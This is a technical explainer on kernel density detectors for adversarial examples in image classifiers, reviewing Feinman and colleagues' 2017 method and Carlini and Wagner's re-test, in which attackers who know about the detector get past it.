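# Kernel density estimates in feature space as a detector of adversarial examples

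## How the detector works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a bagel and an altered copy that looks the same to a person but that a classifier labels a piano. One response is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a separate test that every input has to pass before anyone relies on its label. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes detectors, which only decide whether to reject an input, from defences that try to classify the altered input correctly.

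Kernel density estimation is an old statistical method for measuring how densely data lie around a given point. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) applied it to the internal features of a neural network to detect adversarial examples. The detector flags an input if few training examples of the class the network chose lie near it in feature space. Most tests of the detector date from 2017 and 2018 and used small image classifiers.

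### The classifier and its features

A classifier here is a neural network that takes in an image as a list of pixel intensities and returns one probability for each class. A typical layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's output by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The final layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, whether or not it is correct.

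The detector uses the outputs of the last hidden layer, which are used to compute the logits. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) used a network for small colour photographs in which this layer has 256 units. The network converts the 3,072 numbers that represent an image into 256 activations in this layer, which form the image's feature vector.

Training pushes images of the same class towards similar feature vectors, because the final layer must separate the classes using only weighted sums of those features. Two photographs of ships can be close together in feature space even if they differ at nearly every pixel. Feinman and colleagues measured density in feature space rather than pixel space because they expected the deeper layers to give each class's data a simpler shape, in a space of manageable dimension.

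The feature vector also determines the label, since the logits are weighted sums of its entries. An attacker who changes the label has therefore moved the feature vector across a boundary between two classes, however small the change to the pixels. The detector's success depends on where the vector ends up beyond that boundary.

### The attacks

The source class is the true class of the image that an attacker starts from. An attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The attacks in the studies below all use gradients. Training also uses a gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight, to adjust the weights. The attacks instead use the gradient that measures how the output changes with each pixel.

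The fast gradient sign method alters an image in a single step. It computes whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the classifier's error, then shifts each pixel in that direction by the same small amount, ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). One of their networks mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a detector cannot rely on low confidence alone.

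The basic iterative method repeats that step many times with small shifts, clipping the image after each one so that no pixel moves too far from its original value. Feinman and colleagues ran two versions. The early-stopping version ends as soon as the network mislabels the image, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary. The long-running version continues for a fixed number of iterations, well beyond the point at which the average image changes label.

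The saliency map attack makes large changes to a few pixels, unlike the gradient sign methods, which alter many pixels slightly. It uses gradients to find the pair of pixels that would most raise the target class's score and lower the other classes' scores, changes that pair, and repeats until the label changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack treats the task as an optimisation problem. For an original image x and a target class t, it looks for the altered image x′ that minimises

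‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( highest other logit − logit of t, −κ ).

The left-hand term keeps the change small. The right-hand term falls as the target class's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and it stops falling once the target leads by κ. A search over the constant c balances the two terms so that the attack succeeds with little distortion. With κ = 0 the attack produces low-confidence examples, which the network only just assigns to the target class, while larger values produce high-confidence examples. The logits are weighted sums of the features, so the target's lead over another class is proportional to the feature vector's distance past the boundary between them. κ therefore controls how far into the target class's region the attack moves the feature vector.

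The attack has three versions, which measure the size of the change in different ways. Feinman and colleagues used the version that minimizes the number of altered pixels. A few months later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) retested the detector in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, using the version that minimizes the Euclidean distance given above.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the method. An uninformed attacker knows the classifier, including its weights, but does not know that a detector exists. An informed attacker has full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, and searches for an input that fools both. Researchers call the uninformed attacker "zero-knowledge" or "oblivious", and the informed attacker "perfect-knowledge" or "white-box". The term "white-box" can be confusing because in Aldahdooh and colleagues' scheme it describes knowledge of the classifier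 alone, which makes the uninformed attacker a white-box attacker too.

Carlini and Wagner also define an attacker with intermediate knowledge, who knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. They treat the uninformed attacker as the easiest to defend against, so a detector that fails against that attacker will also fail against the others.

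### The images

Most of the evidence comes from three collections of small images, each with ten classes. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 pixels on a side. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, of airplanes, cats, frogs, trucks and six other classes. Its training set has exactly 5,000 images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), so each class density has 5,000 terms when the detector uses all of them.

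SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. Netzer, Wang and colleagues, who introduced the dataset, describe reading characters in such scenes as far harder than reading handwritten digits. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Street View House Numbers* lists 73,257 cropped digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 as extra material.

CIFAR-10 is considerably harder to classify than MNIST. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 with networks of nearly the same design. Clean MNIST digits usually lie well inside their class, but many clean CIFAR-10 photographs do not, so a detector that treats unusual inputs as suspect has a harder job on CIFAR-10 even without an attack.

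### The procedure

The detector needs a trained classifier and its training set. It then works as follows.

1. Run every training image through the network once and store the feature vectors, sorted by class.
2. When a new input arrives, compute its feature vector and read off the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance from the input's feature vector to each stored vector of the predicted class, convert each distance into a kernel value, and average the values. The average is the class density.
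4. Take the negative logarithm of the class density, so that a sparse neighbourhood gives a high score, and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

The source class plays no part in this, since nobody running the detector knows it. In symbols, if f(x) is the feature vector of the input x, and x₁ to xₙ are the n training examples of the predicted class, then

class density of x = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

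The function inside the sum is the Gaussian kernel. It equals 1 when the two feature vectors coincide and falls to 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ. The bandwidth σ therefore sets how far each training example's influence reaches, and the detector's results depend heavily on it. The exponent lacks the factor of 2 used in the normal distribution, so σ here is about 1.41 times the standard deviation of the corresponding bell curve. The formula also omits the constant that would make it a true probability density. For a fixed bandwidth, that constant shifts every score by the same amount and does not change their order.

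The papers give different versions of the formula. Feinman and colleagues use an average when they introduce the method and a plain sum when they apply it to feature vectors. The choice does not affect the ranking on CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size. When classes differ in size, a plain sum inflates the densities of inputs in larger classes, so the same threshold has a different meaning for each class. Carlini and Wagner's version divides by the class size but omits the minus sign in the exponent, which is evidently a misprint because the density would then grow with distance.

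Setting the threshold requires only clean inputs. The operator chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, say 5%, scores a batch of clean inputs, and sets the threshold so that 5% of them score above it. The batch should contain only images the network has not trained on, because a training image lies at distance zero from its own stored vector, which adds a kernel value of 1 to its sum, and because networks fit their training images better than new ones. The CIFAR-10 network that Carlini and Wagner trained in 2016 labelled 98% of its training images correctly, but only 80% of new ones. A threshold based on training images would probably cause more false alarms than intended.

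### Measuring success

The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues call the true positive rate the detection rate and count only attacks that change the label, which is sensible because a failed attack does no harm. A stricter threshold raises both rates and a laxer one lowers both, so either rate is hard to interpret without the other.

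Many studies report the AUC, the area under the ROC curve, as a single number that covers all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, with one point for each threshold. The AUC equals the chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

A high AUC can make a detector look better than it is in practice, because AUC includes performance at thresholds nobody would use and doesn't reflect how rare attacks are. Suppose one input in a thousand is adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. Among a thousand inputs, it will raise on average about 50 false alarms and 0.9 true ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty will be real.

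### The cost of the sum

The detector computes the distance from each new input to every stored example of its predicted class. Doing this directly for m inputs over n data points in d dimensions takes mnd operations (Laenen, Macgregor and Sun, 2025, *Dynamic Similarity Graph Construction with Kernel Density Estimation*). For CIFAR-10, with 5,000 stored examples per class and a hidden layer of 256 units, that is 5,000 × 256, or 1.28 million operations per input. This is modest for a network of that kind, whose second convolutional layer alone needs more than twenty times as many multiplications. The stored vectors for all ten classes contain 12.8 million numbers, which take up about 51 megabytes at four bytes each.

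The computation per input grows in proportion to n, the number of stored examples per class. Summing over a random sample of them can be faster, but this advantage shrinks for inputs with low densities, which are the ones the detector treats as suspicious. *Spectral Toolkit of Algorithms for Graphs* (2024), a technical report on software for such computations, gives a running time for sampling that is inversely proportional to the lowest density one wants to estimate accurately. For densities around 1/n, sampling is no faster than the full sum. An estimate used only to place an input below the threshold can be rougher and therefore take less computation. The hashing technique on which Laenen and colleagues build reduces the work per input to roughly the fourth root of n for a Gaussian kernel, ignoring factors for dimension and accuracy.

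### An example in one dimension

Suppose the feature vector has one entry, so every input is a point on a line, and σ = 0.5. The kernel at distance d is then exp(−4d²). The source class has training features at 0, 0.5 and 1.0, and a second class has them at 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0. The classifier assigns everything above 2.0, the midpoint between the two groups, to the second class.

A typical clean input of that other class has the feature 3.4. Its distances to the three training features are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, which give kernel values of 0.527, 0.961 and 0.237. The density is their average, 0.575. The same calculation gives the densities of three more inputs that the classifier places in the same class. The detector flags an input when its density falls below 0.1, or equivalently when the negative logarithm of the density exceeds 2.30.

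| Input | Feature | Density under predicted class | Negative logarithm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean input | 3.4 | 0.575 | 0.55 | passes |
| Unusual clean input | 4.6 | 0.082 | 2.51 | false alarm |
| Attacked input, just past the boundary | 2.2 | 0.026 | 3.64 | caught |
| Attacked input, pushed further | 3.2 | 0.542 | 0.61 | missed |

The attacked input at 2.2 resembles one produced by an early-stopping or low-confidence attack. It has crossed the boundary and lies in the gap between the classes, where there are no data. The one at 3.2 lies farther on, in the middle of the wrong class's training features. Its density is nearly that of the typical clean input, so the detector's score can't distinguish it from a clean input.

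With the threshold lowered to 0.05, the detector would no longer flag the unusual clean input at 4.6 but would still flag the attack at 2.2. No threshold classifies all four inputs correctly, because any threshold high enough to flag the attack at 3.2 also flags the clean input at 4.6. The attacked input has the lower density in three of the four possible pairs of one attacked and one clean input, so the AUC is 75%.

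Pushing an input further does not always help the attacker. An input pushed to 5.0 would land on the far side of the class, where the density is only 0.006, and the detector would catch it easily. The classifier would still be more confident about it than about the input at 3.2, because confidence depends on distance from the boundary, while density depends on distance from the data. In a space of 256 dimensions, an input can be far from both the boundary and the data in many more directions.

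### The assumption under test

The detector works if attacked inputs land away from the predicted class's data, as at 2.2, and fails if they land among them, as at 3.2. Feinman and colleagues expected the first case for a geometrical reason. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and many researchers picture them as lying on a thin surface, or manifold, with a region for each class. Moving along the surface turns one realistic image into another and can change what it depicts. Because an adversarial change doesn't alter what the image depicts, they reasoned that it must push the image off the surface. Their working assumption was therefore that adversarial examples do not lie on the data manifold.

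This argument concerns images, but the detector measures distances between feature vectors. A network that reduces 3,072 numbers to 256 maps many different images to the same feature vector, and an image that lies off the surface of realistic pictures can still land where the wrong class's feature vectors are dense. Feinman and colleagues expected density estimates to do poorly on inputs that are very close to the wrong class's data. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens, and the answer may vary with the attack, the dataset and the network.

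The experiments use two comparisons that sound alike. The before-and-after comparison compares an altered input's density under its predicted class with the original's density under its own predicted class. For example, an original at 0.6 is classified correctly and has a density of 0.575 under the source class. An attack that moves it to 2.2 lowers the density to 0.026. An attack that moves it to 3.2 lowers the density only to 0.542, and the detector misses it because many clean inputs have lower densities. An attack can also raise the density, as when it moves an original from 0, on the edge of the source class, to 3.2 and the density rises from 0.462 to 0.542. A study may therefore report that attacks nearly always lower the density without having shown that a threshold can detect them.

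The between-class comparison compares a single input's density under the predicted class with its density under another class. The attacked input at 2.2 has a density of 0.026 under the predicted class and 0.001 under the source class. Although its density is much lower than before the attack, the wrong class still fits it about 25 times better than the right one. Someone running a detector never has the original input, so the before-and-after comparison is a tool for researchers. The between-class comparison needs only the input that arrived, so it can form part of a detector.

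## The original detector of Feinman and colleagues, 2017

Feinman and colleagues, who worked at the security company Symantec, built their detector from class density and dropout uncertainty, which measures how much a network's outputs vary when random units are turned off. They added dropout uncertainty because they expected density to miss some attacks, and their main results use both measurements.

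### Why the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues relied on two earlier papers for the idea that deep layers give each class's data a simpler shape. In one of them, *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012), Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues proposed that deeper layers "unfold" the data. A class may form a curved surface in pixel space, so the point halfway between two of its images is not a realistic image. If a deep layer flattens the surface, the halfway point stays on it. Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces by averaging two examples and converting the average back into an image. An average of raw pixels could have two overlapping mouths, while the average from the second hidden layer had one.

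Gardner, Upchurch and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Manifold Traversal*, used deep features to change what a photograph depicts. To make a face look older, they moved its features away from those of young faces and towards those of old ones, then searched for an image with the new features. The resulting faces had wrinkles and grey hair. They chose the direction using the difference between two averages of Gaussian kernels, one over the young faces and one over the old, which is close to comparing the densities of the two classes. Feinman and colleagues cited this as evidence that moving along the surface of realistic images changes an image's true label.

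Neither paper tested the kind of layer that the detector uses, the last hidden layer of a small classifier. Bengio and colleagues' networks learned without class labels. Gardner and colleagues used three convolutional layers of a 19-layer classifier, which gave 1.67 million numbers for a 250-by-250-pixel image. The detector's layer gives at most a few hundred, and training shapes it to separate the classes rather than to describe the image. The two papers support using deep features in general, but they are weak evidence for using this layer.

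Bengio and colleagues also suggested that plausible inputs fill a larger share of the space in deeper layers. When they moved in a straight line between examples of two classes, the path in pixel space passed through implausible images, while the path in the deeper layer went almost directly from one class to the other. A density detector relies on attacked inputs falling in sparse space between the classes. If classifiers behave like these networks, using a deeper layer makes the classes simpler to model but leaves less of that space.

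### Where an altered input can land

Feinman and colleagues assumed that an altered input lies off the data manifold. They then distinguished three situations, based on how far the input is from the predicted class's data and from the decision boundary.

In the simplest case, the attack moves the input across the decision boundary but leaves it far from the predicted class's data. A density estimate should easily detect such an input.

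The input may instead lie in a pocket, an empty region partly surrounded by data from the predicted class. Such an input is close to that data and far from the boundary. The idea goes back to the earliest work on adversarial examples in neural networks.

Finally, the input may be close to the boundary and to the data of both classes. This case follows a suggestion by Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, that adversarial examples arise where a class boundary runs close to the surface the data lie on.

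The density estimate has trouble detecting adversarial examples in both the pocket and boundary cases. The kernel depends only on distance and barely falls over short distances, so an input slightly off the data manifold scores almost the same as one on it.

Dropout uncertainty was meant to cover these cases. It should work near the boundary, because switching off units shifts the boundary slightly and a nearby input may change label between runs. The argument is weaker for an input in a pocket, which is far from the boundary and may keep its label in every run. Feinman and colleagues described pockets as a significant difficulty for detection, but they did not sort their attacked inputs into the three situations, so we cannot estimate from their results how common pockets are.

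### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on a few of them. Normally all units are active once training is over. To measure uncertainty, Feinman and colleagues kept dropout on and ran each input through the network 50 times. They computed the variance of each class's probability over the runs and averaged the variances over the classes. If pₜ꜀ is the probability of class c in run t, with T runs and C classes, then

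U(x) = (1/C) · Σ꜀ [ (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ꜀² − ( (1/T) · Σₜ pₜ꜀ )² ].

Suppose there are two classes, and half of the runs give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give 0.1 and 0.9. The variance is 0.16 for each class, so U is 0.16. If every run gives 0.5 and 0.5, the average prediction is the same but U is zero. U measures how much the runs disagree, so it misses uncertainty that is the same in every run.

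The justification comes from *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015), which showed that training with dropout approximates inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a range of functions compatible with the data rather than a single one. The model is uncertain where those functions disagree. Feinman and colleagues used a one-dimensional Gaussian process to illustrate how uncertainty differs from density. Two test points were equally far from their nearest training points, but the model's uncertainty was much higher at one than at the other.

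Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, gave a reason to use the variance. It approximates the mutual information between the label and the network's weights, which is how much one would learn about the weights from the correct label. This is low for a digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 if the network has seen similar digits, and it should be high for an image unlike anything in the training set. A more common measure, the entropy of the average prediction, is high in both cases and would flag the ambiguous digit as an attack.

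Smith and Gal also mapped an MNIST network's uncertainty across a two-dimensional space of generated images. They found "holes", regions far from the data where the network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense, and suggested that attacks can exploit these holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, their mutual-information detector reached AUCs of only 49% to 73% against successful attacks.

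Even those modest figures are disputed. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the code behind several such claims, including Smith and Gal's, and found implementation errors. In their own tests, which included dropout networks, detection failed even when the attacker targeted only the classifier's accuracy. However, they rejected inputs based on the entropy of the average prediction, which Smith and Gal had already found mostly did worse than guessing on the cats and dogs images. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against the variance that Feinman and colleagues used. Using variance, Carlini and Wagner detected 75% of an uninformed attacker's inputs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

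*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) still draws on both ideas. It compares a batch of inputs with a set of clean ones, using features from the last hidden layer. It measures how widely the features spread and how they respond to random noise added to the inputs. Batches of ten were enough to detect attacks with ε = 4/255 almost every time, but an alarm does not identify which inputs in the batch were altered. Zhou and colleagues assume less than Feinman and colleagues did, since they allow attacked inputs to be either more or less spread out than clean ones.

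### Following an attack on MNIST

Before the main experiment, Feinman and colleagues applied the basic iterative method to a few MNIST digits. After every step they computed two densities for the altered digit, one under the source class and one under the wrong class that the network finally chose. The density fell under the source class and rose under the wrong class, and the two usually crossed near the step where the predicted label changed. Feinman and colleagues concluded that the attack moves a digit away from the correct class's data and towards the wrong class's data without reaching them.

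Only the first half of this conclusion follows from the curves. A rising curve shows which way the digit moves, but not whether it stops short of the wrong class's data. Determining that requires comparing the digit's final density with the densities of clean digits of that class.

The detector uses only the density under the predicted class. This density follows the falling curve until the predicted label changes and the rising curve afterwards, so it drops as the attack approaches the decision boundary and recovers beyond it.

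In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the density is lowest at the boundary, where it is 0.006 under either class. So the before-and-after comparison can give different results for the same attack, depending on when the attack stops.

### Networks, attacks and noise

For the main experiment, Feinman and colleagues trained one network per dataset, each with a dropout rate of one half in its later layers. The MNIST network followed LeNet, an early design for recognising digits, and labelled 98.7% of clean test images correctly. The SVHN network, a LeNet with an extra layer, reached 92.2%. The CIFAR-10 network was deeper, with 12 layers, and reached 82.6%.

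Feinman and colleagues attacked only test images that the network had labelled correctly, since an attacker gains nothing by altering an image that is already mislabelled. They used the unaltered versions of the same images as the clean examples. The evaluation therefore left out the 17.4% of CIFAR-10 test images that the network mislabelled without any attack. A detector in use would also receive such images, and many of them probably have low densities.

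Feinman and colleagues also made a noisy counterpart for each altered image. For the gradient sign attacks, they added random noise to the original image, with the same average size as the attack's changes. For the saliency map and Carlini-Wagner attacks, they changed the same number of pixels as the attack had, but chose them at random. The noisy images counted as negatives alongside the clean ones, so flagging one was a false alarm. This control is useful because a detector that reacts to any disturbance of the pixels would fail it.

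The control is a somewhat harsh test on SVHN, where noise lowered the network's accuracy from 92.2% to 79.2%. The network must have mislabelled at least 14% of the images it had labelled correctly before noise was added. Flagging those images would have helped a user, but it counted against the detector.

### Before and after the attack

The table gives Feinman and colleagues' results for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The size of the change is its average Euclidean length, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The next two columns give the share of altered images with lower density than their originals and the share with higher uncertainty. The last column is the AUC of the detector that combines both measurements.

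| Dataset and attack | Size of change | Density fell | Uncertainty rose | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 6.22 | 95.6% | 92.2% | 90.57% |
| MNIST, iterative, early-stopping | 2.62 | 98.0% | 99.2% | 97.23% |
| MNIST, iterative, long-running | 5.37 | 90.5% | 60.7% | 82.06% |
| MNIST, saliency map | 5.00 | 98.5% | 98.7% | 98.13% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 4.71 | 98.4% | 98.5% | 97.94% |
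| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 2.74 | 70.1% | 74.7% | 72.23% |
| CIFAR-10, iterative, early-stopping | 0.48 | 76.4% | 83.4% | 81.05% |
| CIFAR-10, iterative, long-running | 2.14 | 98.8% | 4.0% | 95.41% |
| CIFAR-10, saliency map | 3.45 | 91.5% | 93.5% | 91.52% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 2.70 | 92.4% | 92.9% | 92.17% |

On MNIST, every attack lowered the density of at least 90% of images. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the density of 92.4% of images, but the fast gradient sign method did so for only 70.1%. The other 29.9% ended up at least as close to the training data of their new class as they had been to the training data of their old one.

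Images altered by the Carlini-Wagner attack had a lower density than their noisy counterparts in 97.5% of cases on MNIST and 90.4% on CIFAR-10. The drop in density therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

On MNIST, the long-running iterative attack lowered the density less often than the early-stopping version, as one would expect if the density recovers beyond the boundary. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the density of 98.8% of images, the highest share in the table, but raised uncertainty for only 4.0%. The network was therefore more certain about nearly all of the altered images than about the originals, even though the altered images lay in sparser regions. This fits inputs that have moved far past the boundary and away from the data, like the one at 5.0 in the one-dimensional example.

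This case is the best argument for using two measurements. Dropout uncertainty fails to detect an attack that continues long enough to make the network certain, but on CIFAR-10 such an attack also made the density very low, so the density estimate could still detect it. Neither measurement made up for the other against the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, where both were weak and the combined AUC was only 72.23%.

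### The detection results

Feinman and colleagues built three detectors for each dataset. Two applied a threshold to a single measurement, either density or uncertainty. The third combined both measurements by logistic regression, which converts their weighted sum into a probability that the input is adversarial. With all attacks pooled, the combined detector reached an AUC of 92.59% on MNIST, 85.54% on CIFAR-10 and 90.20% on SVHN. Across individual attacks, the AUC ranged from 82.06% to 98.13% on MNIST, from 72.23% to 95.41% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.12% to 99.91% on SVHN.

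These results are good for such a simple method, but they are for the combined detector. Feinman and colleagues published ROC curves for each measurement alone, without AUC figures. The curves show that the combined detector did better than either measurement, so the headline figures overstate how well density works by itself. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) published separate figures for each measurement in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*.

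The combined detector also needed examples of attacks in advance, because logistic regression is trained on labelled examples of both kinds. Feinman and colleagues therefore generated adversarial versions of every training image that the network labelled correctly, using the same attack methods as in the test. They had criticised an earlier detector, a second neural network trained to recognise adversarial inputs, for depending on known attacks. Their own detector depends on them much less, because it is a weighted sum of two measurements, with only two weights and a constant to fit. Even so, their description of the method as oblivious to the attack fits the single thresholds better than the combination.

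In Ma and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the detector's performance depended heavily on the attack used to train it. They trained a detector on dropout uncertainty alone, using inputs from the fast gradient sign method, and tested it on the long-running iterative attack. Its AUC was 2.65%, so it ranked nearly every altered image as less suspicious than a clean or noisy one. When they trained it on the long-running attack itself, the AUC was 97.32%. The two figures add up to almost 100%, most likely because the detector had learned in the second case to treat low uncertainty as suspicious, which it could only learn from examples of that attack. Ma and colleagues attributed the low uncertainty to the altered images being so far beyond the decision boundary that dropping half of the units no longer changed the prediction much.

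Something similar may have helped Feinman and colleagues' combined detector, depending on how they trained it. They mention building classifiers for each dataset and attack, but also describe training the regression on adversarial examples from all the attacks. A regression trained only on the long-running attack could use low uncertainty as a sign of an adversarial example. One trained on all the attacks must give uncertainty a single weight, and for most of them high uncertainty is the sign. In that case density must have produced most of the 95.41% on CIFAR-10.

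The attackers were all uninformed and did nothing to keep the density high or the uncertainty low. The experiment therefore shows how ordinary attacks affect the two measurements, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to control the measurements deliberately.

The choice of attack may have favoured the detector as well. Feinman and colleagues used the version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that limits how many pixels change. It runs the Euclidean version repeatedly, each time fixing the pixel that contributes least to the wrong label at its original value, until changing the remaining pixels is no longer enough to produce that label. The few pixels that change can change a lot. Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper described the changes on MNIST as visually noticeable, whereas almost all of the images from the Euclidean version looked the same as the originals.

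The overall changes are also much larger. Feinman and colleagues' Carlini-Wagner images differed from the originals by an average of 4.71 on MNIST and 2.70 on CIFAR-10. With the Euclidean version of the attack, Carlini and Wagner needed only 1.76 and 0.33 on their own networks. Feinman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 changes are about eight times as large, though the ratios are rough because the networks differ.

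A large change could well push the feature vector somewhere unusual and make the attack easier to detect. The table partly supports this. On CIFAR-10, the early-stopping iterative attack made by far the smallest changes, and it lowered the density less often than any attack except the fast gradient sign method. But that method's average change was 2.74, so size cannot be the whole explanation. Still, a careful attacker would prefer the smallest changes, and when Carlini and Wagner tried the Euclidean version on CIFAR-10, it usually raised the density.

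## Carlini and Wagner's re-test, 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and found ways to evade all of them. Two of the ten were Feinman and colleagues' class density and dropout uncertainty, which Carlini and Wagner tested separately. The density results therefore show how well density works on its own.

Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network labelled 99.4% of digits correctly. For CIFAR-10 they used a 32-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, and it reached 91.5% accuracy. It is more accurate than the 12-layer network that Feinman and colleagues used, and two such different networks may well arrange their feature vectors differently.

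### The uninformed attacker

On MNIST, the density detector typically detected adversarial examples made with the Euclidean version of the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker did not try to evade it.

For each CIFAR-10 test image, Carlini and Wagner compared the density of the original with that of the closest adversarial example their attack could find. The adversarial example had the higher density 80% of the time. Feinman and colleagues, using a different network and a different version of the attack, had found that the adversarial example had the lower density for 92.4% of images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the detector cannot work on CIFAR-10, and they tried stronger attackers only on MNIST.

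Carlini and Wagner called the result surprising. The closest adversarial example lies just past the decision boundary, which is where the data are sparsest in the one-dimensional example. For the density to rise, the original must already have been in a sparse part of its own class, or the boundary must run close to the wrong class's data. We can't tell from the count alone which of these happened.

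### What the 80% count implies

The count is a before-and-after comparison, but it still limits how well any threshold can do. Suppose a threshold flags an altered image whose density rose. The original had an even lower density, so the same threshold flags the original too. Each such detection comes with a false alarm. Only the 20% of images whose density fell can add detections without adding false alarms, so if the clean inputs are the originals,

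true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + 20%.

The detector can catch at most 21% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and at most 25% at a rate of 5%. If the density rose for every image, the true positive rate could never exceed the false positive rate, so the detector would do no better than chance.

The same inequality limits the AUC. If the density rises for a share p of the images, the AUC must lie between (1 − p)²/2 and 1 − p²/2, which is between 2% and 68% for p = 0.8. At 80%, the detector therefore can't be good, but it could be slightly better than guessing or much worse, depending on how far the densities rise compared with how much they vary among clean images.

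The table lists invented densities for five images under two attacks. Both attacks raise the density of four images and lower that of the fifth.

| Image | Original | After attack A | After attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| AUC | | 60% | 4% |

Under attack A, the altered image has the lower density in 15 of the 25 possible pairings of an altered image with an original, so the AUC is 60%, the highest possible with five images. Under attack B, it has the lower density in only one. An operator who knew about attack B could reverse the test and flag unusually high densities, but would then miss any attack that leaves inputs in sparse regions.

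Counting how many images have a lower density after the attack gives equally limited evidence. If the density falls for a share q of images, the AUC is at least q²/2. Feinman and colleagues found that it fell for 92.4% of images, which guarantees an AUC of only 43%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The case for their detector therefore rests on the AUCs they measured.

### The informed attacker on MNIST

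Since the detector had worked on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner tested it there against an attacker who knew about it and used both the label and the density score to search for altered images. The attack succeeded but needed larger changes. The average Euclidean distance from the original was 3.81, compared with 2.05 for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner wrote that people begin to notice something wrong with the digits at this size of change.

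Carlini and Wagner also tried an attacker who knew the classifier but not the detector's stored examples. The defender built the density estimate from 95% of the training data, and the attacker built a separate estimate from the other 5%, roughly 3,000 digits. This attacker did equally well, with the same average distortion, so keeping the stored examples secret gave no protection.

Nearly doubling the distortion arguably still hampers the attacker, because an adversarial example is supposed to look unchanged and these digits were starting to look different. Density and dropout uncertainty were the only two of the ten detectors that raised the required distortion by much. The detectors that relied on a second neural network raised it by no more than 30% on MNIST. *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) chose the density detector partly because it had held up better than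 other defences in this re-test, and combined it with a network trained to withstand informed attackers.

Still, 3.81 probably overstates how much the detector hinders an attacker in practice. Carlini and Wagner wanted the detector to do no better than guessing even for a defender willing to reject half of all clean inputs, but they thought a real defender would need a false positive rate well below 1%. Such a defender has to accept inputs with much lower densities, so an attacker could presumably evade the detector with a smaller change. A visible change also matters only if a person looks at the image. A change of 3.81 is smaller than the average for four of the five attacks that Feinman and colleagues ran on MNIST, although the networks differed.

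### The detector as a nearest-neighbour test

Carlini and Wagner believed the detector works much better on MNIST because it is effectively a k-nearest-neighbour classifier applied to the network's features. A k-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the k training examples closest to it.

The connection follows from the density formula. Let d₁ be the distance from the input's feature vector to the nearest stored vector of the predicted class, and let d₂ to dₙ be the distances to the others. Taking the largest term out of the sum gives

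class density = (1/n) · exp(−d₁²/σ²) · [ 1 + Σ exp( −(dᵢ² − d₁²)/σ² ) ],

where the sum runs from i = 2 to n. Each term in that sum is between 0 and 1, so the whole bracket is between 1 and n. Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by σ² gives

d₁² ≤ −σ² · log(class density) ≤ d₁² + σ² · log n.

As the bandwidth σ shrinks, σ² · log n goes to zero, leaving only the squared distance to the nearest training example. Multiplying the scores by σ² doesn't change their order, so a detector with a small enough bandwidth ranks inputs by their distance from the nearest neighbour in the predicted class. With 5,000 stored examples, log n is about 8.5, so kernel density and nearest distance give the same order for any two inputs whose squared nearest distances differ by more than 8.5σ².

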